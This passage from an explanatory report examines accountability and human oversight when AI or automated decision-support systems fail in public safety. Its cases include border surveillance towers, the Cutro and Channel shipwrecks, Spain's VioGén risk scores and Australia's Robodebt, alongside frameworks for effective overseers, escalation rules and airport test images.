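Even a complete report to Congress would leave out response time. The law requires reports on the number and locations of beacons, how often people use them and why. GAO does not list any requirement to report how long agents took to arrive or whether the person was still alive. The statistics could look the same whether help arrived in 40 minutes or nine hours. The reports also don't cover whether a tower had detected the person earlier.

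The Border Patrol expected to finish an assessment of its rescue programme by September 2026. It planned to compare what staff do with what the procedures require. It also intends to design a second assessment of whether the programme achieves its aims. The second matters more here because agents could follow every procedure and still arrive too late.

The towers have a similar gap. GAO found in 2017 that the Border Patrol's data on which technology had helped with an apprehension were inaccurate and unreliable. Agents told the journalists that recording this information is still a low priority. The journalists want CBP to fix these data, audit past deaths near the towers, keep better records of remains, and investigate each new death as a possible surveillance failure.

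### Two warnings at sea

Rescuers can also arrive late when no AI is involved and the authorities have clear warning. Two disasters in European waters are much better documented than the tower cases, and investigators could reconstruct them hour by hour.

On the evening of February 25, 2023, a surveillance plane working for Frontex spotted a wooden boat heading from Turkey towards Calabria in southern Italy. The plane's crew saw one person on deck and no life jackets, and their thermal camera showed signs of more people below. Frontex sent this information to the Italian authorities at about 11 p.m.

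The Italian authorities treated the boat as a law enforcement matter. The Guardia di Finanza, a police force that deals with smuggling and financial crime, sent two vessels to intercept it, and both turned back in rough seas. The coast guard did not start a rescue operation. At about 4 a.m. the boat broke up on a shoal near the beach at Steccato di Cutro, and at least 94 people died, many of them children.

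Italian officials argued that the boat was floating well and moving under its own power, and that nobody on board had called for help. Frontex replied that national authorities decide whether an event is a search and rescue case. But the EU rules for Frontex-coordinated sea operations list other signs of distress besides a call for help, including the number of people on board, the lack of safety equipment and the weather. The plane's crew had reported at least some of these signs. The Italian authorities had about five hours to reclassify the event.

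In July 2025, a judge in Crotone sent six officers, four from the Guardia di Finanza and two from the coast guard, to trial on charges that include negligent shipwreck and manslaughter. The trial opened in January 2026. The prosecutors have to prove that the officers should have acted differently and that acting differently would have made a difference.

The Channel disaster involved many more calls for help. In the early hours of November 24, 2021, an inflatable boat carrying more than 30 people from France to England began to sink. Passengers phoned French and British emergency services. French operators told some callers they were in British waters and should call the British. The British coastguard named the case "Charlie", sent a Border Force vessel called the *Valiant* and broadcast an appeal for nearby ships to help.

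The *Valiant* reached the area and rescued people from other small boats, but did not find Charlie. Coastguard staff came to believe Charlie's passengers were probably among those already rescued, and the search ended. Early that afternoon, a fishing crew found bodies in the water. At least 27 people died, four more are still missing, and two survived.

Several boats had been at sea that night, their positions were uncertain, and their passengers had made overlapping calls, so confusing one boat with another was an understandable mistake. It was dangerous because people could stop searching for a boat marked "probably rescued". They would have kept searching if it had been marked "unresolved". Staff could have checked by comparing the rescued passengers with the people who had called.

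An independent British inquiry, led by the former judge Sir Ross Cranston, heard evidence in March 2025 that coastguard staff often assumed that callers from small boats were exaggerating. They had some reason to, because many boats whose passengers said they were sinking did not sink. But staff who discount every call will also discount the true ones. A border agent who has dismissed many false tower alerts may be tempted to discount real ones in the same way.

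| | Cutro, 2023 | Channel, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Report from a surveillance plane | Phone calls from passengers |
| Classification | Law enforcement, not rescue | Probably already rescued |
| Coordination problem | Police and coast guard did not mount a joint rescue | France and Britain each had part of the information |
| Time before the outcome was clear | About five hours | About half a day |

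Both responses failed because of problems with classification and coordination, not because of AI. Better detection would have added little at Cutro, because the plane had already found the boat. In the Channel, an aircraft might have helped staff tell the boats apart, and investigators criticised the lack of one. But someone would still have had to decide that Charlie was missing and keep the search going.

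The Cranston inquiry published its report in February 2026 and concluded that some of the deaths were avoidable. In a separate criminal case in France, investigating judges placed seven members of the military under formal investigation for failing to assist people in danger. This stage comes before any decision to hold a trial.

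## Who is accountable for a late or wrong response?

A state may have to pay compensation for a failed response even when nobody can show that a single official caused the failure. Being accountable means having to explain what happened and face some consequence, such as a payment, a penalty or the loss of a post. Software and long chains of command make it harder to decide who should be accountable. Scholars have described three ways in which responsibility can be misplaced, and a hypothetical case helps to distinguish them.

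### An alert that waited 40 minutes

Suppose a surveillance tower detects a woman walking alone on a hot night and sends an alert. The only agent on duty opens it 40 minutes later. A patrol leaves at once but finds the woman dead, and a doctor estimates that she would have lived if the agent had opened the alert within 20 minutes. Investigators trace the delay to four causes, each of which added a fixed number of minutes.

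| Cause | Who controlled it | Minutes added | Wait without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vacant second post on the shift | Headquarters | 15 | 25 |
| Extra false alerts from a loose detector setting | Sector commander | 10 | 30 |
| A list that puts groups above lone walkers | Supplier, with headquarters' approval | 10 | 30 |
| An unauthorised break | Agent | 5 | 35 |

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that each one's share can seem too small to blame. Everyone in the table can truthfully say that the woman would have died even without their part in the delay, because removing any single cause would still have left a wait of at least 25 minutes.

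The excuse of having made only a small contribution works better for the agent than for headquarters. Headquarters had the authority to fill the vacant post and change the order of the list, which together would have cut the wait to 15 minutes. Someone who controls several causes can't treat each as a separate small contribution.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn may behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators could predict or control, so it would be unfair to blame either. He called this a "responsibility gap". The idea doesn't fit the 40-minute delay, because anyone who knew the number of alerts and agents could have predicted long waits. It would fit better if the classifier had labelled the woman as a cow because of some odd pattern it had learned.

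Even then, the gap would be narrow. Agents have already reported this kind of mistake, so the agency could hardly call it unforeseeable. Nobody could have predicted the mistake about this particular woman, but officials chose to rely on the classifier without a second check.

One person can also get too much of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters. Elish accepts that the operators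 made the accident worse, but she objects that they took most of the blame when they had limited knowledge and control.

In this hypothetical case, the log would show the agent's name beside a 40-minute delay, but the vacancy would appear in a staffing file that investigators might never open. One way to judge the agent's share of the blame is to imagine another competent agent in the same position who took no break. That agent would have opened the alert after 35 minutes, and the woman would still have died. The agency could fairly discipline the first agent for the break, but not for the death.

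### Does the state know what its machines report?

Legal responsibility often depends on what the authorities knew. If the law treats the state as knowing about an alert only once somebody reads it, an agency can limit what it legally knows by hiring fewer people to read alerts. If the law instead counts an alert as known when it arrives, the agency is treated as knowing everything its sensors report, including thousands of false alarms.

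Stoyanova (2020), in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, examines state responsibility under the European Convention on Human Rights. Because a state is an organisation with no mind of its own, judges compare what it did with what a diligent state would have done. In the phrase "knew or ought to have known", "knew" refers to actual knowledge and "ought to have known" to negligence, although she finds that the case law blurs the two. She also finds that judges decide what a state ought to have known partly by asking how heavy a burden is reasonable and whether action would have prevented the harm.

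Under this approach, an unread alert is good evidence of what the agency ought to have known, because the agency bought the tower to detect people walking there. An unread alert probably doesn't count as actual knowledge.

### The European test

The European Court of Human Rights set out the main test in 1998, in *Osman v United Kingdom*. In March 1988, a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded him and killed his father, Ali. The family argued that the police had missed a series of warnings and so failed to protect the right to life under Article 2 of the Convention.

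Under the *Osman* test, a state breaches this duty if the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. The British government argued for requiring gross negligence or wilful disregard, but the court rejected that as too rigid. The court also said the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. It judged the police by what they could have known at the time and found no breach.

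The court has not decided how the test applies to a machine's unread alert. The table gives a plausible reading.

| Part of the test | How an unread tower alert might fare |
|---|---|
| Authorities knew or ought to have known | Probably met if a reasonably staffed station would have read it in time |
| Real and immediate risk to life | Hard to show from the label "person" alone, easier if the picture shows someone who has collapsed |
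| Identified individual | Uncertain, though a known position might be enough without a name |
| Criminal act of a third party | Absent if the danger is heat or thirst |
| Reasonable measures might have avoided the risk | Depends on whether a patrol could have arrived in time |

A claim might still succeed if no crime was involved, because the court has applied Article 2 to other dangers. In *Safi and Others v Greece* (2022), which involved no AI, it found that the Greek authorities had not done all that could reasonably be expected to protect people on a sinking migrant boat.

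A claim against the state also avoids much of the problem of many hands, because the same defendant is responsible for the vacancy, the detector setting, the agent's break and the decision to accept the supplier's list. The government's best defence would be that it had too few staff, since the *Osman* judgment allows for choices about priorities and resources. A court might accept this defence for one unusually busy night, but it should be less willing to do so for a vacancy that managers had known about for years.

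### Why the same claim is harder in the United States

The European Convention doesn't apply to the US Border Patrol. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but excludes claims about a "discretionary function". Courts first ask whether the rules left the employee a choice, and then whether policy considerations could influence that kind of choice. If both answers are yes, the claim fails, even if the employee chose badly.

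Rescues often fall within this exception. In *Johnson v. United States* (1991), the widow of a climber who died in Grand Teton National Park argued that rangers had been too slow to look for him. A federal appeals court held that decisions about whether, when and how to start a rescue were discretionary. *Gonzalez v. United States* (2016) arose in Arivaca, an Arizona town near the Mexican border. The FBI had information that a vigilante leader planned a home invasion in the area but did not pass it to local police. The attackers killed a man and his nine-year-old daughter. Another appeals court held that the exception protected the FBI's choice, though neither this case nor *Johnson* involved AI.

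By the same reasoning, decisions about how many agents to put on a shift and which alert to answer first would probably be immune. A binding rule that agents must open every alert within ten minutes would be different, because an agent who broke it would have had no choice in the matter. The exception therefore gives agencies a legal reason to keep their procedures vague rather than set binding response times.

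The immunity has limits. In 1955 the Supreme Court allowed a claim that the Coast Guard had negligently let a lighthouse go dark, because ships relied on the light. Someone who presses the button on a Border Patrol rescue beacon relies on the beacon in a similar way, but someone trying to avoid a surveillance tower isn't relying on the tower.

The Coast Guard also lost a case about a distress call. In December 1997, the sailboat *Morning Dew* struck a jetty near Charleston, South Carolina. A watchkeeper heard a short, unclear radio call and did not replay the recording. Hours later, the Coast Guard received a report of cries for help but did not launch a search. All four people on board died. A federal judge awarded their relatives about $19 million, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2002.

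The US Constitution gives less protection than Article 2. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), a mother's estranged husband took their three daughters. She repeatedly asked police to enforce a restraining order against him, but they did not, and he killed the girls. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced.

### VioGén: a score that police rarely change

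Spain has built software into police protection more than most countries have, and a Spanish court has ordered the state to pay for one of the resulting failures. The Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. It covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country.

The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how the software assesses a woman's risk. An officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions, such as whether the aggression has escalated in the past six months. The software gives some answers more weight than others and, until the recent redesign, returned one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. At higher levels, police send patrols and monitor the man's movements,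 and at the extreme level they provide 24-hour surveillance. Women with low scores mainly get follow-up calls.

VioGén is a decision-support system, but it might not use AI. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023), in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres*, point out that the ministry has not published the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the system uses machine learning.

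Officers may raise the level VioGén assigns if they see signs of danger that the form misses, but they may not lower it. They accept the score about 95 percent of the time, officials told The New York Times. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) attributes the same figure to an audit by the research group Eticas, which had limited data. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez conclude that VioGén works in practice like a fully automated system.

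That conclusion is a little strong, since many of the scores may be right, but officers have a reason not to raise them. A higher level requires more protection, and a police union says that in some places one officer looks after more than 100 victims.

Simply accepting a score could also create legal difficulties. The European Court of Human Rights' *Kurt v. Austria* (2021) made risk assessment part of the *Osman* duty in domestic violence cases and required it to be autonomous, proactive and comprehensive. The court used "autonomous" to mean that police must not rely only on the victim's view of the danger. It was not considering software, but an officer who relies only on a score has not formed her own view either. 5 Essex Chambers' *Kurt v Austria* records that the Austrian authorities won by ten votes to seven.

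### What the killings show about the scores

By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry would not disclose their scores, so The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 killings and found that the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low. She won a restraining order a few days later, but family and friends said her husband largely ignored it. He killed her seven weeks after the assessment. Her neighbours said the police had never interviewed them. A higher score doesn't guarantee protection either. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died in a fire at her home three weeks after a request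 for protection failed. Police arrested her former partner.

Women with medium or higher scores were killed at nearly four times the rate of women with negligible or low scores, even though they had more protection, so the 55 deaths in the lower-scored group do not show that the scores were useless. The higher-scored group made up about 17 percent of active cases but 44 percent of the 98 killings. This comparison is rough because the caseload figure comes from 2024 and the killings from earlier years.

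The ministry replied that killings, which affect about 0.03 percent of reported victims, are too rare to predict accurately, and that some happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. It credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent. The system may well have helped, but the ministry has refused outside audits, and a fall over many years could have other causes. VioGén was first built to predict repeat assaults, and the ministry added a separate scale for lethal violence only in 2019.

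### A court orders the state to pay

Stefany González Escarraman went to the Civil Guard near Seville in September 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. The VioGén algorithm rated her risk at the lowest level. A judge refused a restraining order, citing that rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record, and about a month later he stabbed her to death.

Her family sued the state. In September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid, ordered the Interior Ministry to pay €20,000 to each of her parents and €70,000 to each of her two children. The family had asked for about twice as much in total. The court reduced the sum partly because the police had contributed to her death only indirectly.

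*La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) sets out the reasoning. Although the officers had formally followed the procedure and their score did not bind the judge, it gave the judge specialised information, and they had not investigated enough to get it right. They had a medical report of the woman's injuries. Five days after her complaint, her husband walked into her meeting at a municipal support office, where staff saw her shaking and barely able to speak. The Civil Guard was in contact with that office six days before her death but never raised the score.

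The judge's refusal was not part of the claim, because Spanish law has a separate procedure for judicial errors. The Council of State, which advises the government, had therefore recommended rejecting the family's claim and suggested that they use that procedure instead, but the court held the state liable for the officers' part, while recognising that the husband and the judge had also played a part.

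Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, describes the ruling as compensation for a "calculation error". But the reasoning Magro Servet quotes points more to the police work than to the formula, which can't account for evidence that nobody enters.

The court relied on a dissenting opinion at the Council of State that treated the killing itself as proof that the score was wrong. That argument is poor, because some women with a correctly assessed low risk will still be killed, just as some people with a low risk of a heart attack have one. The evidence from the support office is much better, because the officers could have used it at the time. Spanish law is more generous to claimants than *Osman*, since it can require the state to pay even when a public service has worked normally.

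### The redesign

The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, after questions about how well VioGén worked, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). A new version of the software, VioGén-2, had been running since October 2024. The accompanying police procedure took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025).

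Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an Interior Ministry order, removed the lowest risk level, which meant "no risk detected". It acknowledges an apparent mismatch between that label and the serious attacks that sometimes followed. Four levels remain, starting at "low". Officers can still raise a score but not lower it. They must reassess active cases within 72 hours at the extreme level, seven days at high and 30 days at medium, and the software now flags potentially lethal cases to the judge.

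Renaming a category does not add officers. Police were monitoring 101,962 cases in 2024, up 22.3 percent in a year, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*.

A less prominent rule could matter more for accountability. Officers who can't give a case the protection it needs must tell whoever controls the staff and resources, and record this in the system. An officer with too many cases can thus report the problem up the chain of command and keep proof that she did, which makes it hard for her superiors to claim they didn't know.

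### Robodebt: five years to act on a warning

Passing a warning up helps only if the people above act on it. Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, used a fixed rule and no AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have claimed too much and would have to prove otherwise.

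Government lawyers recognised the problem before the scheme began.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal that reached Cabinet in 2015 left out averaging and said no new law was necessary |
| From March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt | The Department of Human Services did not appeal, which avoided a public ruling, and kept the scheme going |
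| August 2018 | Draft advice from the law firm Clayton Utz found the practice unlawful | Officials left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The government announced in May 2020 that it would repay A$721 million. Refunds began that July, more than five and a half years after the lawyers' first advice. The government also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in a class action settlement, which a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

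In July 2023, a royal commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services in 2015, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It also found that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct. Those still employed faced penalties such as fines and demotion, but the commission could not penalise people who had left, and the code does not cover ministers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

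Robodebt does not fit the idea of a responsibility gap, because people inside the government understood the error and had written it down. It has some features of the problem of many hands, since the lawyers who knew about the error could not stop the scheme and their advice did not reach the Cabinet, which could have. But some of the people between the lawyers and the Cabinet were more than minor contributors, because a senior official who withholds a warning can be the main reason a mistake continues.

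### What each party can fairly answer for

Responsibility should depend on what people could know and change. The table applies this to a decision-support system such as a surveillance tower or VioGén.

| Party | Can fairly answer for | Cannot fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Examining cases competently and reporting when there are too many | A long queue, or an error that the screen gave no means of noticing |
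| Commander | Staffing each shift, setting priorities and acting on reports from below | Posts that headquarters refuses to fund |
| Agency and minister | Choosing and testing the system, funding enough staff, correcting known errors and compensating victims | Every death that a perfect response could have prevented |
| Supplier | Performance as promised, default settings and disclosure of known weaknesses | A patrol that the agency failed to send |

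The duties in the supplier's row are the hardest to enforce. In the United States, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects a military contractor from many design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts disagree about how far this protection extends beyond military equipment. Anduril replied about the border deaths that CBP operates the towers after delivery. That is a fair answer to a complaint about dispatch, but not to one about a misleading label.

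The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Nnawuchi and George (2025) argue in *Decoding accountability* that people harmed by border systems would still have faced serious obstacles under it. Claimants would have needed to make a plausible case before they could obtain evidence about a system they didn't understand. The proposal also did not cover harm where the AI only advised a human decision-maker, so it would have excluded most decision-support systems. A revised directive on defective products covers software, but applies only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

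Some people may be unable to find out whether AI played a part in a decision about them. Vavoula (2024), in *Algorithmic Accountability Through the "Human over the Loop"*, finds that the laws behind the EU's linked migration databases never mention AI by name, although several components appear to depend on it. She therefore gives a larger role to outside supervisors, such as data protection authorities, who can examine a system without waiting for someone who was harmed to work out what went wrong.

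In the 40-minute case, a fair outcome might be a reprimand for the agent who took a break and compensation from the agency for the woman's family. The commander would have to justify the detector setting, and the supplier would have to explain why its list put lone walkers last. Headquarters would bear the most responsibility, because it left the post vacant and approved the list. Compensation alone might not change the agency's behaviour, since it comes from public funds and could cost less than a second agent on every shift.

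## What does effective oversight require?

An official can fairly be held responsible for a response only if she could have changed it, knew enough to act and was in a fit state to do so. She needs the same abilities to oversee effectively. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) build their account on this link in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and set out what a person needs in order to do that reliably.

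### Four conditions for one overseer

The tower examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Condition | What it means | How an agent might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | She rejects an alert, but the station sends the patrol anyway |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk | Her screen shows a label but no picture |
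| Self-control | She can choose any available action and carry it out | She is in the eleventh hour of a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests | Her bonus depends on how many alerts she clears |

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. She has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or the office ignores her decisions by default. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, so oversight fails if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, even though the overseer has done nothing wrong.

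Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also what makes someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this view, an agent who had no time to look at an alert was not an effective overseer of it and is not to blame for the outcome. An agency that blames her for an accident has to show that she had the power and knowledge to prevent it.

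The definition is deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the task. It is also partly circular, because when an overseer misses an error, one can nearly always say afterwards that she lacked some relevant knowledge. The four conditions therefore work better as a checklist for designing a job than as a way to predict who will do it well.

Sterz and colleagues drew on existing research, without running an experiment, to list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, from training to exhaustion. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This gives the account some indirect support, but it is evidence about how people feel and doesn't show that giving overseers more power prevents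 more crashes.

Fitting intentions may depend on the job as much as on the person. In a study by Faas and colleagues, experts who checked AI grading wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully to the work and have contact with other overseers. A border agent who spends eight hours alone dismissing pictures of cattle has few of these conditions.

### From one overseer to an organisation

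The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts the same four conditions but puts more of the burden on employers. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

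The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends enough time for each review, no penalty for overriding the system, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and regular outside audits. It also describes two ways to have a second person check a decision. The second reviewer can confirm or challenge the first reviewer's decision, or both can judge the case at the same time without seeing each other's answers. Separate judgments take the same number of people and keep the second reviewer from following the first, so they suit a doubtful face match.

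Explanations are less certain to help. The EDPS recommends explainable systems but cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. When the software's advice was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A clear picture and the recording of the previous ten minutes would probably help a tower agent more than a sentence about why the classifier was confident.

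Most of the EDPS's examples are cases where oversight failed. They are good evidence that overworked or powerless reviewers don't protect people, but weaker evidence that the recommended measures would.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a structure that connects three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs. In systemic oversight, someone studies results over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. At a border station, an agent might correct the label when a classifier identifies a group of people as cattle. An engineer would notice that the same tower had made this mistake six times in a month, and a compliance officer could order the agency to stop using the classifier until the supplier fixed it.

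This structure addresses a weakness of the Allegheny child-welfare hotline, where workers compensated for many wrong scores but the fault that caused them continued. Someone looking for a pattern needed to see the workers' corrections.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. These were exercises on paper, and nobody has yet shown that organisations using the template have fewer harmful errors. The agreement among the three accounts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two academic papers share two authors and the EDPS took its four conditions from Sterz and colleagues.

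### Time, authority and equal effort

An agency can set a time budget per case by testing its own staff under different time limits to find when they begin to miss errors. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

If a tower alert needs 75 seconds, forty alerts an hour take up 50 minutes of one agent's time. That is close to the point where queues grow quickly, so the agency needs a second person on call for anything above that load. The agency should use the 75 seconds to set staffing levels, not to limit the time spent on each alert. An agent may close an obvious cow in five seconds and use the time saved on a doubtful shape. If nobody else is available, the supervisor decides which alerts will wait and records that decision, so that agents don't have to make up for the shortage by looking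 less carefully.

Someone on the current shift must have the authority to stop the system. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, controllers and their supervisors can ignore a recommendation immediately and disable a malfunctioning tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that naming a manager who neither understands the system nor can change it does not secure responsibility. A border agency could name the shift supervisor and a deputy, let them stop the system first and explain later, and rehearse the procedure. The rehearsal should include whatever replaces the detection tower, such as a patrol or a staffed camera, because switching off a tower in a desert creates its own risk.

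Equal effort means that agreeing with the system takes as many steps as disagreeing with it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding an output may leave a bad output alone. The UK's immigration tool reportedly has this problem, since caseworkers have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whatever the caseworker decided. If a caseworker handles 60 recommendations and each explanation takes three minutes, she would spend about 18 minutes explaining whether she rejects none or half of them. The agency would also learn why caseworkers accept recommendations.

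### Labels that travel with a claim

A source label on a machine-written claim would have helped the officers who nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. A useful label is attached to each claim, because a note at the bottom saying "AI assisted with this report" could refer to anything from spelling to the central finding. The label records which tool produced the claim, which document supports it, and whether a named person has compared the two. When a staff officer shortens the report, the software keeps the labels on the remaining claims, and it marks any claim without a label as unverified.

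The document reference matters most because it reduces the work of checking. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), on general-purpose AI in policing, argues that properly checking an AI's analysis means repeating it. An agency therefore can't have both full oversight and the full time savings. This is a serious problem for a summary of 10,000 messages, but less so for a decision that depends on one fact, such as what a ship is carrying, because an officer can check that fact against the manifest without checking the rest of the summary.

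None of these works tested such labels. Readers may stop noticing them if nearly every sentence in military reports eventually carries one, so commanders would also need a rule against starting an armed operation based on a claim still marked unverified.

### When nobody answers

Escalation after a deadline automatically passes an unanswered alert to another person. The clock should stop only when somebody records a decision, because an agent can open an alert and then take a radio call before deciding. The next person also needs time to respond. If every overdue alert goes to one supervisor, she will receive the most alerts on the busiest nights, when she has the least time for them.

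The last step therefore needs a default action, which the agency should choose according to which error is worse. The EDPS makes a similar point about training. Overseers at a bank and a clinic should watch for different mistakes, because a wrongly blocked payment annoys a customer, while a patient whose cancer is missed may die.

A little arithmetic makes the choice explicit. Let p be the chance that an unanswered alert concerns a real emergency, M the harm of failing to send help to one, and F the harm of sending help needlessly. Sending help by default causes less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

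p > F / (F + M)

If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as a wasted trip, an agency should send help whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent. It should therefore respond even when 98 of every 100 unanswered alerts turn out to be rocks or resting walkers, since the remaining 2 percent is above that threshold.

The same formula gives the opposite result for detention. If wrongly detaining someone is four times as bad as wrongly letting someone go, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent, and an alert that nobody has examined will rarely reach it. The ratios are moral judgments that software can't supply, so a minister or commander should set them and sign off on the resulting threshold. F must also include the harm to anyone else who needed the team while it was away.

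### Logs, and an inquiry into every missed emergency

A log of each stage records when the tower detected someone, when the alert arrived, who opened it, what the screen showed, what that person decided, and when a patrol left and arrived. Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example includes records that nobody can alter and tools that replay an incident. Replay is valuable because it shows investigators what the agent saw before the outcome was known. The agency should also keep a sample of detections that raised no alert, so that investigators can check whether any were people.

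CBP usually keeps footage for no more than 30 days, so a practical rule would be to preserve all recordings from nearby towers as soon as anyone finds a body or reports a person missing, and to keep the log for several years.

Whenever somebody dies or nearly dies within a tower's view, there should be an inquiry. The EDPS advises investigators to look for root causes before blaming an individual. When a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS suggests asking, "Why did the system allow an unmanaged alert burden?" People from outside the station should lead the inquiry, because the station's managers may have caused the burden.

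Journalists counted about 1,050 deaths near US border towers over roughly 11 years, or a little under two a week for the entire border, so the workload of studying the deaths looks manageable. Near misses would add many more cases, but they are worth studying because survivors can say what happened.

### Test images at airport security

Airports use a technique called threat image projection to measure whether their screeners are paying attention. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals that the item was artificial, and she examines the bag again without it. If she doesn't press the button, the system records a miss.

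The idea of mixing artificial signals with real ones is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and factory inspectors. Planted images also make targets less rare, which should help screeners notice real ones.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images, which were shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years and appeared in about 3 percent of bags. To test whether screeners' scores on these images reflected their ability to detect real prohibited items, the researchers compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle such items through in their baggage. Screeners caught 79 percent of the real items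 on average. A screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79 percent chance to about 85 percent.

A few images are not enough to measure one screener's performance reliably. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. The number rose over the four years as scores approached the maximum and the images no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they learned to recognise the images.

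*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) partly supports the second worry. In the study, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners also caught a higher share of planted images than of real items in the covert tests, so someone who catches 90 percent of planted images would not necessarily find 90 percent of real weapons.

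Planted images can also reveal fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security screening, describes a study in which detection under a high workload fell after ten minutes, by 2 percent at first and then faster as the shift went on. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. Border agents who watch alerts for hours might benefit from a similar rotation.

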